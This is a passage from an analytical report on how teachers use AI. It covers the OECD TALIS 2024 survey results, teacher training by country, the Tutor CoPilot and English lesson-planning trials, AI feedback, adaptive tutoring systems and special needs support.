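The answers on incorrect recommendations are probably the most outdated. Chatbots made more mistakes in 2024 than they do now, so a teacher who tried one then and gave up may have a worse opinion of AI than its current performance justifies.

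The published TALIS results don't cover the central concern of the OECD's January warning, that students produce better work with AI without learning more. TALIS therefore doesn't show whether teachers share that concern. The closest question, about passing off work, is about honesty. A pupil who openly uses a chatbot with the teacher's permission isn't misrepresenting anything but may still learn nothing.

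### Why most teachers had not used it

Teachers who had not used AI could give the OECD more than one reason. According to the Education International article, 75% said they lacked the knowledge or skills, 48% thought AI should not be used in teaching, 33% felt overwhelmed by having to bring new technology into their teaching, and 12% said their school did not allow AI.

The OECD's *Teaching for today's world*, the chapter of the TALIS report that covers AI, is less clear. It states that "three in four teachers" lack the knowledge or skills to teach using AI, without adding that this covers only teachers who hadn't used it. As a share of all teachers, the figure is about 48% (75% of the 64% who hadn't used AI). Similarly, about 31% of all teachers, not half, had not used AI and objected to its use in teaching. The January report describes non-users as feeling overwhelmed, as if this were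 true of all of them, and omits the 33% figure.

Because "only" 48% of non-users oppose AI in teaching, that article suggests that many of the others want to use it but don't know how. This is surely true of some, but others may have no objection to AI and no interest in it either. At least 23% of non-users must have given both of the two most common reasons, since 75% and 48% add up to 123%. A training course could teach these teachers how to use AI, but they would still have to be persuaded that they should.

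### What the survey can't show

Martina Di Ridolfo of the European Trade Union Committee for Education pointed out to Yanatma that the OECD did not ask how often teachers use AI. A teacher who used ChatGPT once to write a quiz counts the same as one who plans every lesson with it. The 36% is therefore best understood as the share who had tried AI at least once in a year. The share who relied on it must have been smaller, perhaps much smaller.

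Teachers also had to decide what counted as AI. Two colleagues might use the same reading program that adjusts its texts to each pupil, but only one might know that it runs on AI. People also tend to give answers they expect others to approve of. In Singapore, where the education ministry has built AI features into the national learning platform, a teacher might be inclined to report using AI, while a teacher in a country with stricter rules might keep quiet about a lesson plan from a chatbot. The OECD advises caution in comparing countries for reasons like these. Such reporting differences could easily explain a gap of a few points, such as the one between Lithuania (39%) and Belgium (33%), but not the 60-point gap between Singapore and France.

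Teachers' use of AI also varies by subject within countries. In the United States, the research organisation RAND found in a survey from the 2023–24 school year that almost 40% of English or science teachers had used AI, compared with 20% of mathematics teachers and general elementary teachers. Vincent-Lancrin and Vidal suggest that teachers in subjects such as English more often design or adapt their own lessons. Teachers in poorer schools were also less likely to use AI.

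### What has changed since 2024

The survey's biggest limitation is the age of its data. Teachers answered in 2024 about the previous 12 months, so some of the use they described dates from 2023, when ChatGPT was about a year old. The French government began training teachers in AI nationwide in 2025, so the 14% figure for France may already be well out of date.

A 2025 French survey found much higher use at universities, where 80% of teachers had used generative AI. University teachers do different work, including research, and many teach students who already use AI heavily, so the difference between 14% and 80% doesn't show a trend. But the pattern of tasks is similar. About half (49%) had used AI to prepare courses and 26% to draft assessments, while only 13% had used it to correct students' work and 8% to give marks.

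In a national survey of about 4,000 Estonian teachers, published in 2025, 53% said they used AI tools in their work. In TALIS, only about a third of Estonian lower secondary teachers had used AI. The OECD sampled 3,338 teachers there (Toome, 2025, *Global teacher survey*), so both samples were large and chance can't explain the gap. The national survey also covered other levels of school and asked about work in general, so a teacher who had used a chatbot only to draft an email might have answered yes in that survey and no in TALIS. The national survey may also have been done later, when more teachers had tried AI.

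The table compares these teachers with the Estonian students who used AI for their studies in 2024. Surveys differ on how far the teachers were behind the students.

| | Students | Teachers, national survey | Teachers, TALIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower secondary | 74% | 66% (with primary) | About a third |
| Upper secondary | 90% | 50% | Not surveyed |

The national figures for teachers are odd. If 66% of primary and lower secondary teachers and 50% of upper secondary teachers used AI, an average of 53% would mean that about four in five of those surveyed taught in upper secondary schools. That seems unlikely in a national survey, unless it included other groups as well. The 40-point gap between students and teachers in upper secondary schools is therefore uncertain, though a larger share of students than teachers used AI in every version of the comparison.

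Like many of their students, Estonian teachers used AI to save time, mainly on preparing materials and routine work. Saving time is a better reason for a teacher than for a student, because the effort is the point of homework but not of preparing a worksheet. Confidence, access to tools and support from the school were among the best predictors of whether a teacher used AI. Years of experience made no difference once the researchers accounted for such factors, and older teachers were, if anything, slightly more likely to use it.

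Estonia's plan to give upper secondary students chatbots from September 2025 also included AI licences for teachers, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ.

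## Differences between countries in training teachers to use AI

In the OECD's TALIS 2024 survey, an average of 38% of lower secondary teachers across the OECD said their professional learning in the past year had covered AI. In Singapore 76% said so, and in France 9%.

These figures count teachers who had any training at all. The OECD listed several topics, including "using artificial intelligence for teaching and learning", and asked whether teachers' professional learning had included them. Murillo and Herrero's *Can Teacher AI Literacy Reach Those Who Need It Most?* (2026) gives the exact question. The OECD did not ask how long the training lasted, so a teacher who heard about ChatGPT for ten minutes at a staff meeting could answer yes, as could one who took a term-long course.

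### Training rates by country

The OECD gives exact training rates for only a few education systems in the text of its report. The ranges in the table follow from the report's statement that only four systems exceeded 60% and from the OECD's launch slides, which rank 54 systems by training and by use.

| Education system | Had AI training | Rank for training | Had used AI | Rank for use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
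| Singapore | 76% | 1 | 75% | 2 |
| United Arab Emirates | Over 60% | 2 | 75% | 1 |
| Korea | Over 60% | 3 | 43% | 25 |
| Slovenia | 38–60% | 8 | About a third | 37 |
| Australia | 38–60% | 12 | 66% | 4 |
| New Zealand | 38–60% | 16 | 69% | 3 |
| Estonia | 38–60% | 18 | About a third | 36 |
| Finland | 38–60% | 30 | 27% | 45 |
| OECD average | 38% | | 36% | |
| Italy | 16–38% | 43 | 25% | 47 |
| Denmark | 16–38% | 51 | About a third | 33 |
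| French Community of Belgium | 16% | 53 | 23% | 51 |
| France | 9% | 54 | 14% | 54 |

The OECD is pleasantly surprised that 38% of teachers had received AI training, since ChatGPT was less than two years old at the time. Training in older subjects was still much more common. For example, 67% of teachers had learned about using digital tools in their teaching. Primary teachers were generally less likely than lower secondary teachers to have had AI training, with a gap of 30 percentage points in Australia. Korea was the only country where they were more likely to have had it.

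More teachers told the OECD they had a high need for training in AI (29%) than in any other area, including teaching students with special needs (about 25%). The share for AI was over half in Costa Rica, Morocco and Shanghai, but under 20% in Estonia, Italy and Slovenia. A high need doesn't always reflect a lack of courses, since Shanghai ranked sixth for training, although Morocco ranked third from last.

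Almost 20% of teachers reported a need for AI training but had received none. Combined with the other averages, this implies that roughly a third of untrained teachers felt a high need for training, compared with about a quarter of trained teachers. Many courses may have been too short or too poor to meet the need, or they may have made teachers aware of how much they had to learn. The OECD suggests both explanations for the eight education systems where trained teachers were more likely than untrained ones to say they needed training.

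### What non-users say stops them

Among teachers who did not use AI, 75% said they lacked the skills, 48% objected to AI in teaching, and 37% said their school lacked the infrastructure.

Only 12% of teachers who did not use AI, or about 8% of all teachers, said their school did not allow it. The share of schools with a ban could be different, because these are percentages of teachers. *TALIS 2024 Insights and Interpretations* (Schleicher, 2025) wrongly applies the non-users' figures on opposition and bans to all teachers.

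Korean teachers were about seven times as likely as French teachers to have been trained to use AI. Yet among teachers who had not used AI, the share who said they lacked the skills was almost as high in Korea (76%) as in France (79%). France had many more non-users, so teachers who had not used AI and said they lacked the skills made up about 68% of all teachers there. The figure for Korea was about 43%, which is still high for a country that ranked third for training.

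### Does training lead teachers to use AI?

Countries that train more teachers in AI generally have more teachers who use it. Of the 54 systems in the OECD's slides, 43 are either above the OECD average on both measures or below it on both. The correlation between the two rankings is about 0.8, where 1 would mean an identical order. An article on Education International's website welcomes the link as a sign that teachers are getting guidance rather than using AI on their own.

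The link has three plausible explanations. Training may give teachers the confidence to try AI, teachers who already use AI may sign up for courses on it, or governments that favour AI may promote both training and use. TALIS can't distinguish between these explanations because it covered training and use over the same 12 months and didn't record which came first.

Studies of individual teachers give some support to the idea that training leads to use. *The Relationship Between Korean Primary School Teachers’ Participation in AI-Related Professional Development* (2026), an analysis of TALIS data on 3,123 teachers, found that those with training were more likely to use AI, even after accounting for their beliefs about AI, their confidence in teaching and how innovative they considered their school. The analysis can't rule out that some of them began using AI before their training.

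*Global Evidence on the Mediating Role of Teachers' AI Beliefs* (2026) makes the stronger claim that training influences both teachers' beliefs about AI and their use of it. The links are weak, at about 0.16 standard deviations each. All 34,628 teachers in the sample had already used AI, so the study can't show whether training leads teachers to start using it. The data also look odd, because 92% of these teachers reportedly had five years' experience or less, although more than half were 40 or older.

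Murillo and Herrero analysed data on 108,136 teachers and found that those who were confident with digital tools, or worked closely with colleagues, were more likely to have had AI training, which fits the idea that keen teachers seek it out. Teachers who reported the highest need for training were no more likely to have had it than those who reported no need. Murillo and Herrero see a risk that courses mainly help teachers who are already ahead.

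That risk is real, but teachers reported their needs after any training they had taken, so some of the pattern could be because courses worked. A teacher who felt a high need in January and took a good course in March might have reported only a moderate need when surveyed in May.

National policy is a good explanation for Singapore, where the government promotes both training and use, but a poor one for New Zealand. School News' *New Zealand teachers use AI more than most OECD countries* reports that teachers there are among the heaviest users of AI, although the country has been slow to develop a national AI strategy. That year, 69% of them had used AI and no more than 60% had been trained in it, so at least 9% had used it without any training.

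In Korea, at least 17% of teachers had training in AI but had not used it for teaching. A lack of equipment may be one reason. According to the OECD's country note, 52% of Korean teachers who had not used AI said their schools lacked the infrastructure.

Estonia's national survey is a useful check because differences in national policy can't explain why some Estonian teachers use AI and others don't. Non-users tended to lack skills, confidence or opportunities for training, or to be unsure of AI's value for teaching. Training may lead teachers to use AI, but using AI also builds confidence, so non-users may lack confidence because they haven't used it. The OECD attributes adoption in Estonia partly to "capacity-building", but the survey can't show that training increased it.

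Many non-users say they lack the skills to use AI, so training probably leads some teachers to start, but these surveys can't show how many. A government that can't train everyone at once could find out by choosing at random which schools to train first, then comparing them with the schools still waiting.

### Singapore, Korea and France

In *Singapore Teachers Embrace Digital Technologies and Benefit from Strong Professional Development* (2025), Singapore's education ministry says its teachers are ready for AI because it has worked on both their skills and the platforms they use. Since the country launched a national AI strategy in 2019, the ministry has gradually added AI tools to the Student Learning Space, the online platform that schools share. One tool drafts feedback on short answers, and another helps teachers analyse what a class has written. A third guides students with questions,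 and teachers can limit each student's exchanges with it and read the conversations afterwards.

A shared platform should make training easier, because a course can cover software that every teacher has. Singapore's teachers may also have more time for courses, since they teach for 18 hours a week, compared with an OECD average of 23, although their total working week is longer. The ministry's 76% figure is the share of teachers who had training, and its announcement gives no course content, hours or evidence of what they learned.

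Korea gives teachers more choice over their training. Its online network, Knowledge Spring, connects 10,000 teachers who can ask one another for advice and pick training materials to suit their needs. But 93% of Korean teachers said lack of time was a barrier to professional learning, compared with 63% across the OECD. Only 43% said the training they had taken that year, on any subject, had clearly improved their teaching, against an OECD average of 55%.

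French teachers were even less satisfied, at 35%, according to the OECD's note on France. In France, 56% said a lack of relevant courses was a barrier. The share who had training in digital tools fell by 6 percentage points between 2018 and 2024, while the OECD average rose by 12. France's 9% for AI training therefore looks like part of a wider problem with teacher training, though caution about AI may have contributed.

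About 24% of French teachers reported a high need for AI training in the 2024 survey. This was below the OECD average, although only special needs training ranked higher among their priorities. The French government began nationwide AI training in 2025, and Estonia began its AI Leap programme for upper secondary schools that September, so the 2024 figures are a baseline for judging both programmes.

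### What the training would have to teach

The OECD suggests that teachers may need to focus more on how students think and learn, and less on what they hand in. If its January warning is right, showing teachers how to produce worksheets faster will do little to help students who use chatbots learn.

For the teacher of Ana, the invented pupil who copied her algebra homework from a chatbot, this would mean learning that nine correct answers don't prove she understands equations. The teacher could ask Ana to explain one of her steps aloud, or give the class two similar problems without phones the next morning. A good course would also have teachers rewrite one of their own assignments, deciding which steps a chatbot may do and which the pupil has to practise. It should include lessons on checking what AI writes, although the PISA results offer little evidence that such lessons raise science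 scores.

Schleicher writes that teachers in most places have taken up AI marking without formal policies or consistent training. If a teacher uses a chatbot to mark homework that a student had another chatbot write, the teacher learns almost nothing about the student from the marks.

TALIS can't distinguish this kind of training from a demonstration of worksheet software, and it didn't test pupils. Murillo and Herrero cite several programmes that improved teachers' knowledge of AI, their skill in teaching with it or their willingness to use it. They also cite a study of 532 teachers in which those with more frequent AI training rated the quality of their teaching with AI more highly. These results are all for teachers, so it is unclear whether pupils learned more.

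The Gemini trial in Sierra Leone measured pupils' learning, but teachers of the Gemini and comparison classes had the same one-day training, so the trial can't show how much of the gain depended on the training. Including some Gemini classes whose teachers had no training would have shown this.

Research on teacher coaching in general is more advanced. The OECD cites a 2018 meta-analysis of 60 studies by Kraft, Blazar and Hogan, in which coaching programmes with fewer than 100 teachers improved teaching and pupils' achievement more than larger ones did. The OECD suggests this is probably because good coaches are hard to find in large numbers. This should be an even bigger problem for AI coaching, because few teachers have had time to become good at teaching with AI.

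## AI as an assistant to tutors and teachers

Good coaches are scarce, so many new tutors and teachers have to learn on the job. Researchers at Stanford University tested a cheaper kind of help, an AI that advises tutors during a session. The pupils never used the AI themselves, so they could not have it do their work.

### Tutor CoPilot

Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) ran the *Tutor CoPilot* trial with FEV Tutor, a company that provides online mathematics tutoring during the school day. The trial lasted two months from late March 2024, in nine schools in one southern US district. The pupils were in grades 3 to 8 and had scored below grade level in the previous spring's state test.

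Tutors and pupils typed to each other in a chat window, with the problem and a shared whiteboard on the same screen. Half the tutors, chosen at random, also had a Tutor CoPilot button. If a pupil wrote, for example, that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5, the tutor could press the button to send the lesson topic and the last ten messages, with names removed, to GPT-4. A suggested reply would appear, which might ask the pupil whether 2/5 is more or less than 1/2. The tutor could edit it, ask for another, or pick a different strategy from a menu that included a simpler question, a similar problem and the full solution.

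The researchers wrote the instructions for GPT-4 by drawing on experienced teachers who had thought aloud about how they would respond to pupils' mistakes. Dorottya Demszky, one of the researchers, told the OECD in an interview for its January report that the model performed significantly worse without the teachers' input.

783 tutors and 1,013 pupils took part in the trial. Its headline figures of 900 tutors and 1,800 pupils are the starting numbers, which include tutors who left before the trial began and pupils who never had a session.

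Each session was meant to finish with an "exit ticket", a short test that pupils take without the tutor's help. Pupils passed it in 66% of sessions with tutors who had the button and 62% of sessions with tutors without it. Sessions in which the pupil never attempted the test count as fails. Under the OECD's distinction, the test measures learning rather than task performance, although pupils took it only minutes after the teaching.

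Tutors used the tool in only 29% of the sessions where they had it. If it had no effect in the other sessions, the gain in the sessions where they used it was about 14 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues found no significant effect on the district's end-of-year mathematics test. This is weak evidence about the tool's effect, because pupils switched between tutors with and without it and most had very little exposure to it. The researchers estimate that a full year of sessions with the tool would raise scores by about 0.024 standard deviations, roughly a third of the yearly gain in the Tennessee trial of Khan Academy. Detecting an effect that small would require about 16,000 pupils. But the tool cost about $20 per tutor a year, while training programmes can cost $3,300 or more per teacher, so even a small gain could be good value.

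In their messages, tutors with the tool asked pupils to explain their thinking about 10% more often, and were less likely to offer generic encouragement such as "That's a good try!". But requests for an explanation made up only about 3% of all messages, so a 10% increase means about three more in every thousand messages. This may be only part of the reason pupils did better. According to the paper's original abstract, tutors with the tool also gave away the answer less often, but in the revised analysis that difference could be due to chance.

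The 18 tutors interviewed generally found the tool helpful, especially for explaining difficult ideas. Their main complaint was that its suggestions were sometimes "too smart" for the pupils and needed simplifying. The pupils rated their sessions about the same with or without it.

Rose Wang, the lead author, worked part-time with FEV Tutor to build the tool, so she had an interest in its success. But the team registered its main hypotheses and analysis plan before seeing the data.

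### Which tutors gained most

| Tutors | Pass rate without the tool | Pass rate with it | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62% | 66% | 4 |
| Lower-rated | 56% | 65% | 9 |
| Less experienced | 61% | 68% | 7 |

The editorial at the front of the OECD's report wrongly attributes the 9-point gain to "low-experience tutors". The pupils who gained 9 points were taught by the tutors with the lowest quality ratings, which FEV Tutor had based on observations of their sessions before the trial. The less experienced tutors' pupils gained 7 points. A note under a later chart in the report describes the result correctly.

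The difference matters when deciding who should get such a tool. A tutoring company that followed the editorial would give it to new recruits and might overlook weak tutors who had worked there for years.

The claim that weaker tutors benefit more is also less certain than the table suggests. The estimated effect was close to zero for tutors who were both highly rated and experienced, which makes sense because they had less to learn from the suggestions. But the differences between groups were not statistically significant, so the trial is only suggestive evidence about whom the tool helped most, though it is good evidence that the tool helped overall.

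### Lesson planning in England

Most teachers who use AI use it to prepare lessons. *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (2024), an independent evaluation by Roy, Poet and colleagues at the National Foundation for Educational Research, tested whether this saves time. The trial followed 259 science teachers in 68 secondary schools in England for ten weeks in the summer term of 2024.

The researchers assigned whole schools at random. According to the Education Endowment Foundation's *Teachers using ChatGPT alongside a guide*, 129 teachers in 34 schools were to prepare lessons for Years 7 and 8 (ages 11 to 13) with ChatGPT and received a guide to using it from the consultancy Bain & Company. The other teachers agreed to prepare these lessons without generative AI.

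In the second half of the trial, the teachers with ChatGPT spent an average of 56.2 minutes a week preparing these lessons, 25 minutes (31%) less than the other teachers, who spent 81.5 minutes. The OECD describes this difference as a reduction, as if the same teachers had become faster, but the two figures come from different groups.

The time saving is large given how little the teachers used ChatGPT. They typically used it for only one or two activities in a lesson, most often to write questions and quizzes or find ideas, and they used it less as the weeks went on. Most used it for only some of their classes, so a teacher who used it for every class might save more than 25 minutes a week. Teachers generally spent the saved time on other planning or teaching tasks, or worked less.

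An expert panel checked the quality of a sample of lesson resources from both groups without knowing how the teachers had made them. Roy and colleagues found no evidence of a difference. The OECD goes slightly further, stating that teachers saved time "without compromising the quality" of their plans and resources. But a panel that sees only a sample could miss a modest decline, and a worksheet that looks good to an expert may still confuse a class of 12-year-olds.

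The trial's main hypothesis, according to its entry in the ISRCTN register of trials, was that ChatGPT would reduce teachers' workload, and the result supports this. The trial did not measure whether pupils learned more or less, so it can't show whether AI-assisted planning improves or harms teaching.

Demszky told the OECD that she had not seen any studies of whether general lesson-planning tools such as MagicSchool work. The available evidence was mostly usage figures and users' opinions. In one of her projects, teachers much preferred warm-up activities written by AI or by experts to those in a published mathematics curriculum, and on some criteria they rated the AI's activities above the experts'. The teachers were judging the materials, so these ratings do not show what pupils learned from them.

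### Replacement, complementarity and augmentation

In chapter 7 of the OECD report, Mutlu Cukurova distinguishes three ways for teachers to work with AI. They are easiest to compare on a single task. Nadia, an invented history teacher, has 30 essays to mark on the causes of the First World War.

In replacement, the AI does the teacher's task. Nadia uploads the essays, and the software marks them and sends comments to the pupils. She saves an evening, but she doesn't find out that a third of the class thinks the assassination in Sarajevo was the only cause of the First World War.

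In complementarity, the AI supplies something Nadia would struggle to produce herself, and she stays in charge. It might sort the essays by the causes they mention and show her that ten discuss only the assassination. She reads the essays, decides the marks and plans a lesson on the alliances.

Augmentation requires Nadia and the AI to question each other's judgements. She gives an essay 12 out of 20, and the software flags another essay with the same weakness that she gave 15. She replies that the second essay used better evidence, then notices that her marking criteria don't mention evidence and rewrites them. The marks are now fairer than she or the software would have produced alone, and she marks better the next time, even without the software.

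Cukurova divides these forms into five levels, from a simple request for a quiz to the kind of argument Nadia had. Different tasks suit different levels, so he doesn't present them as a progression that every teacher should work through.

The framework is useful because it distinguishes between Nadia's three evenings, all of which could be described as "using AI for marking". It is less useful as a guide to what works. The OECD's executive summary calls augmentation "the most effective approach", but Cukurova himself says it is hard to achieve and that current tools rarely challenge a teacher's decisions.

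Cukurova cites two studies as evidence for the more advanced forms. In one, AI cut marking time by 44% and raised accuracy by 6%. In the other, ten mathematics experts who wrote teaching material with AI reported that it halved their workload, and learners still made significant gains with the material. Neither study tested whether the people using AI became more skilled, as Cukurova acknowledges, so the results fit complementarity at least as well as augmentation.

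The review of 106 experiments that Gašević and Yan also cite is another reason for caution. In 58% of cases, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. The combination was more likely to outperform both when the person was better at the task than when the AI was. If this also holds for teaching, augmentation could become rarer as models improve, because teachers would more often make a good suggestion worse by changing it.

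Tutor CoPilot's AI complemented human tutors by suggesting replies for them to choose from. FutureEd contrasts it with the AI tutor that Google and Eedi tested in British classrooms, which it sees as a move towards replacing human instruction. FutureEd expects school districts to have to choose between reaching more pupils and keeping the human relationships that help them learn.

### What students make of AI feedback

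Feedback is an obvious task to share with AI, because a teacher with 30 essays can rarely comment in detail on all of them. The OECD's overview concludes from several studies that AI feedback is about as good as human feedback. In one study, students who received feedback based on GPT-4 learned about as much as those whose feedback always came from instructors. A meta-analysis of all kinds of AI feedback had a similar result.

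AI and teacher feedback are not interchangeable. In a comparison by Dai and colleagues, the AI's comments on essays were more polished and slightly more likely to address how students worked and checked their progress, while teachers' comments were shorter. Teachers and AI also often disagreed about the strengths and weaknesses of the same piece of work, so a student could be told to fix different things depending on which one gave the feedback.

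Students tend to find human feedback more credible and meaningful than AI feedback. Some prefer it even after rating the AI's feedback as better, which suggests that they care who wrote it as well as what it says. A teacher's comment also shows that someone has read the work.

The OECD argues that students are more likely to act on feedback they trust, and that a human check is "essential" for AI feedback to be trusted and effective. The first claim is plausible, but the second goes too far, because students in the studies above learned about as much from AI feedback as from human feedback. Checking also takes some of the time AI saves. If Nadia reads every essay closely enough to judge the AI's comments, she has already done much of the marking.

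JeepyTA, the AI university teaching assistant that Baker and colleagues built, lets instructors decide whether to check its replies before students see them. It cut the median wait for an answer from about seven hours to two. Students rated it about as highly as human assistants for clarity, accuracy and professionalism, but lower for motivating them and guiding their development.

The share of students with top grades on essay assignments rose from about 64% to 95% when JeepyTA gave them feedback. The OECD takes this as a sign that well-designed feedback can greatly improve revisions. Under the OECD's distinction between task performance and learning, however, this is a gain in task performance, because the students revised their essays with the AI's comments in front of them.

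### Feedback on teachers' own lessons

AI can also give teachers feedback on their teaching. Demszky's group at Stanford has built software that analyses the transcript of a lesson and sends the teacher a private report. The report shows, for example, how much of the time the teacher talked and how often they built on a pupil's idea.

The group has run more than four randomised trials of such feedback, including one in ordinary classrooms published in 2025. Demszky told the OECD that teachers who received two reports used the recommended techniques up to 20% more than those who received none. Their pupils were also more likely to attend and to hand in assignments, but the trials did not rigorously measure learning. Most of the analysis came from older language software that sorts sentences into categories. Demszky finds that generative AI summarises lessons well but still has trouble recognising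 good teaching.

Some teachers found the reports hard to act on because they needed time to reflect. In a 2025 working paper, Demszky and colleagues had human coaches go through the reports with teachers. The teachers felt less judged because they and the coach were both looking at evidence from a third party. This approach still requires coaches, but it may make better use of their time.

### Could teachers lose their skills?

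The OECD warns that teachers who hand over too much planning, marking and feedback to AI may stop developing professionally, or lose skills they already have. Cukurova calls this risk "cognitive atrophy". It would result from the same cognitive offloading that the OECD worries about in students.

There is little direct evidence for this. Cukurova relies on the Boston essay experiment, which tested students and did not establish lasting harm even to them. He also cites an analysis by Anthropic of millions of conversations with Claude, which suggests that people in education often have AI produce content rather than work on it with them. As he points out, the records can't show whether teachers then rewrote the material or threw it away.

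Interviews with 57 teachers in Sweden and Australia suggest that many rewrite AI's output. These teachers described a lot of extra work checking it and adapting it to their classes. This counts against the idea that teachers have stopped thinking about their lessons, but it also suggests that AI may save less time outside a trial than in one.

Tutor CoPilot's suggestions showed tutors how an expert would respond, which might have built their skills. But in a survey at the end of the trial, tutors with the tool were no more confident than the others about recognising pupils' mistakes, and felt no more effective at correcting them. Wang and colleagues have not yet tested how well tutors keep what they learned after they lose access to the tool. The trials of lesson reports are more encouraging, because teachers did all the teaching themselves and changed how they taught.

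The English trial can't settle the question either. Ten weeks is a short time for teachers to lose planning skills, and the researchers didn't ask the ChatGPT group to plan without it afterwards. In *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education* (2026), education specialists were still debating whether gains in efficiency must reduce reflection, and called for rigorous studies.

The risk is probably greatest for new teachers. Someone who has taught fractions for 15 years loses little by having ChatGPT write another quiz. A trainee who has never written one hasn't yet had to work out which wrong answers pupils are likely to give, and will need that knowledge in class. Yet inexperienced teachers also have the most to gain from good suggestions and the least time to plan. A teacher training college could reasonably ask trainees to plan their first lessons alone, then let them use AI if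 they explain what they changed.

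## Personalised learning, special needs, privacy and school rules

Adaptive learning systems automatically choose which problem each pupil should try next, a skill new teachers have to learn. Schools were using these systems long before ChatGPT, and the OECD counts them among the most widely used digital learning tools.

### How an adaptive system works

The software estimates what a pupil knows, chooses a problem to suit that estimate, and updates the estimate when the pupil answers. In one common method, Bayesian knowledge tracing, the estimate is the probability that the pupil has mastered a particular skill.

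Sami, an invented 11-year-old, is learning to add fractions. The software starts by estimating a 50% chance that he has mastered this skill. It assumes that pupils who have mastered the skill slip on 10% of problems, and that pupils who haven't get 20% right by guessing. It also assumes that a pupil who hasn't mastered the skill has a 10% chance of mastering it with each problem.

Sami gets the first problem wrong. Out of 100 pupils like him, 50 would have mastered the skill, but 5 of those would slip and get the problem wrong. Of the other 50, 40 would get it wrong. Only 5 of the 45 wrong answers would come from pupils who had mastered the skill, so the estimated chance that Sami has mastered it is 11%. Allowing for the chance that he learned from his mistake raises the estimate to 20%.

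| Problem | Sami's answer | Estimated chance that he has mastered the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Before starting | | 50% |
| 1 | Wrong | 20% |
| 2 | Right | 58% |
| 3 | Right | 87% |
| 4 | Right | 97% |

After Sami's first answer, the software might give him an easier problem, with two fractions that have the same denominator. If the software requires 95% before a pupil moves on, he starts a new topic after his fourth answer.

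All of this assumes that Sami's answers are his own. If he copied them from a chatbot, the estimate would rise just as fast and the software would move him on to problems he couldn't do. An adaptive system can therefore overestimate learning, just as a teacher can when judging it by homework marks.

### What generative AI adds, and what it makes less reliable

A chatbot can answer questions that the designers of an older system never anticipated, such as why Sami can't add two fractions by adding the top numbers and then the bottom numbers. It can also try another explanation if the first fails, and it can do both in other subjects, such as history or biology. Developers can build a chatbot tutor much faster than an older system.

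Gašević and Yan explain in the OECD report that a traditional tutoring system has separate components for the subject, the pupil, the teaching strategy and the user interface. Most generative AI tutors rely on a language model for all of these. The model sometimes invents facts and doesn't follow its teaching instructions consistently. They also found very little evidence that existing tools keep any estimate of what the pupil knows. They cite a 2025 study by Borchers and Shou, in which tools based only on a language model adapted less well to pupils than conventional tutoring systems did.

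A chatbot's reply can seem personal because it uses Sami's name and refers to his last mistake, even if nothing in the software tracks what he knows. A more promising design has conventional software estimate his knowledge and choose the problems, while the chatbot handles the conversation. The British platform Eedi did something similar by adding each pupil's predicted performance to the chatbot's instructions. According to the OECD, Korea has licensed AI tutors for its schools that offer adaptive practice along with generated explanations and dialogue.

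Researchers have evaluated the older systems much more thoroughly. Two meta-analyses cited in the OECD report found average effects of between 0.42 and 0.66 standard deviations. A 2020 review of promising computer-assisted programmes, many in mathematics, found effects from 0.18 to 0.63.

Gašević and Yan point out that the Nigerian after-school programme's result of 0.31 is below these averages, and suggest that earlier AI tutors may have been more effective. That is possible, but the Nigerian figure also reflects AI skills and extra lessons, so the comparison is weak evidence for it.

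The average results for older systems are also a poor guide to what a school would gain by buying one. In Tennessee, the gain with Khan Academy exercises matched to each pupil's level was only 0.06 standard deviations a year.

Some people expect far larger gains because of Benjamin Bloom's 1984 "two-sigma problem", named for a gain of two standard deviations from one-to-one teaching. The OECD report cites it as the inspiration for personalised tutoring. Human tutoring typically produces a gain of about 0.3 standard deviations, so software that matched human tutors would still fall far short of Bloom's figure.

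### Pupils with special educational needs

Pupils with disabilities have used AI for years without calling it that. Speech-to-text software lets a pupil who finds handwriting difficult dictate an essay, and text-to-speech reads a worksheet aloud to a pupil with dyslexia. Other tools turn photographed notes into text or translate instructions. The OECD classes all of these as non-generative AI. A chatbot can now do similar work and can also rewrite a difficult passage in simpler language.

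The OECD's warning about performance and learning applies differently to pupils with special needs. Suppose Inés, who has dyslexia, listens to a text about volcanoes instead of reading it. If the lesson is about volcanoes, the software removes an obstacle to learning. She would do worse without it, but that matters no more than a short-sighted pupil doing worse without glasses. If the lesson is meant to improve her reading, the software does the reading she needs to practise. A teacher therefore has to decide lesson by lesson, because a rule that always allows or always forbids the software will sometimes be wrong.

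In the TALIS survey, about 13% of lower secondary teachers in the EU had used AI to support pupils with special needs. In the few countries that also surveyed primary schools, primary teachers who used AI were often more likely than their lower secondary colleagues to use it for this purpose or to adjust the difficulty of materials. The gap was especially large in France and the Netherlands. The OECD thinks these teachers may be using assistive technology and adaptive software, which may or may not involve generative AI. The figures are therefore weak evidence that primary teachers are using chatbots to help these pupils.

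There is much less evidence on whether the pupils benefit. The OECD's overview cites no experiment on this, and the TALIS survey covered what teachers said they did without measuring the results. The report mentions a consultation by England's Department for Education, in which 567 people, mostly teachers, saw extra support for pupils with special needs as one of the opportunities of generative AI. These respondents were self-selected and were giving their expectations.

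The closest trial evidence is on low-achieving pupils, many of whom have no special needs. In Sierra Leone, weaker students gained almost nothing from Gemini, and the researchers suspected that poor reading was one reason. A chatbot that replies in paragraphs could be a bad fit for a pupil like Inés unless it also reads them aloud. A useful trial would give pupils with dyslexia a chatbot that reads its replies aloud, then test their subject knowledge and unaided reading separately.

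### A writing project in Brazil

Most of the tools so far need a device for every pupil or pair of pupils, and a good internet connection. Seiji Isotani, a computer scientist then at the University of São Paulo, told the OECD about a project that needed neither.

Brazilian pupils had missed almost two years of school during the pandemic, and the government asked Isotani's team to help those in grades 5 to 9 with their writing. More than 90% of schools had some internet access, but often only in the principal's office. The pupils wrote essays on paper, and the teacher photographed the pages with a phone. When the teacher next left the phone in the office, an app uploaded the photos to a server. The server analysed the essays and sent back a summary for each pupil and class, with suggestions for teaching.

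The team chose those suggestions from methods and materials that researchers had already developed. If a class had trouble with complex sentences, for example, the system might recommend reading and debating a text on whether the school cafeteria should serve pizza or salad.

About half a million pupils in 1,500 municipalities took part over a year. Isotani said the team found benefits, but in the interview he gave no figures and described no comparison group. The project is better evidence that such a system can run at this scale than that it improves writing.

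Isotani's team used older methods rather than generative AI, although the OECD's executive summary mentions their work while discussing what generative AI could do in places with poor infrastructure. When they later tried generative AI, it corrected pupils' spelling as it read the photographs, which hid the mistakes the teacher needed to see.

### Unequal access and unequal benefit

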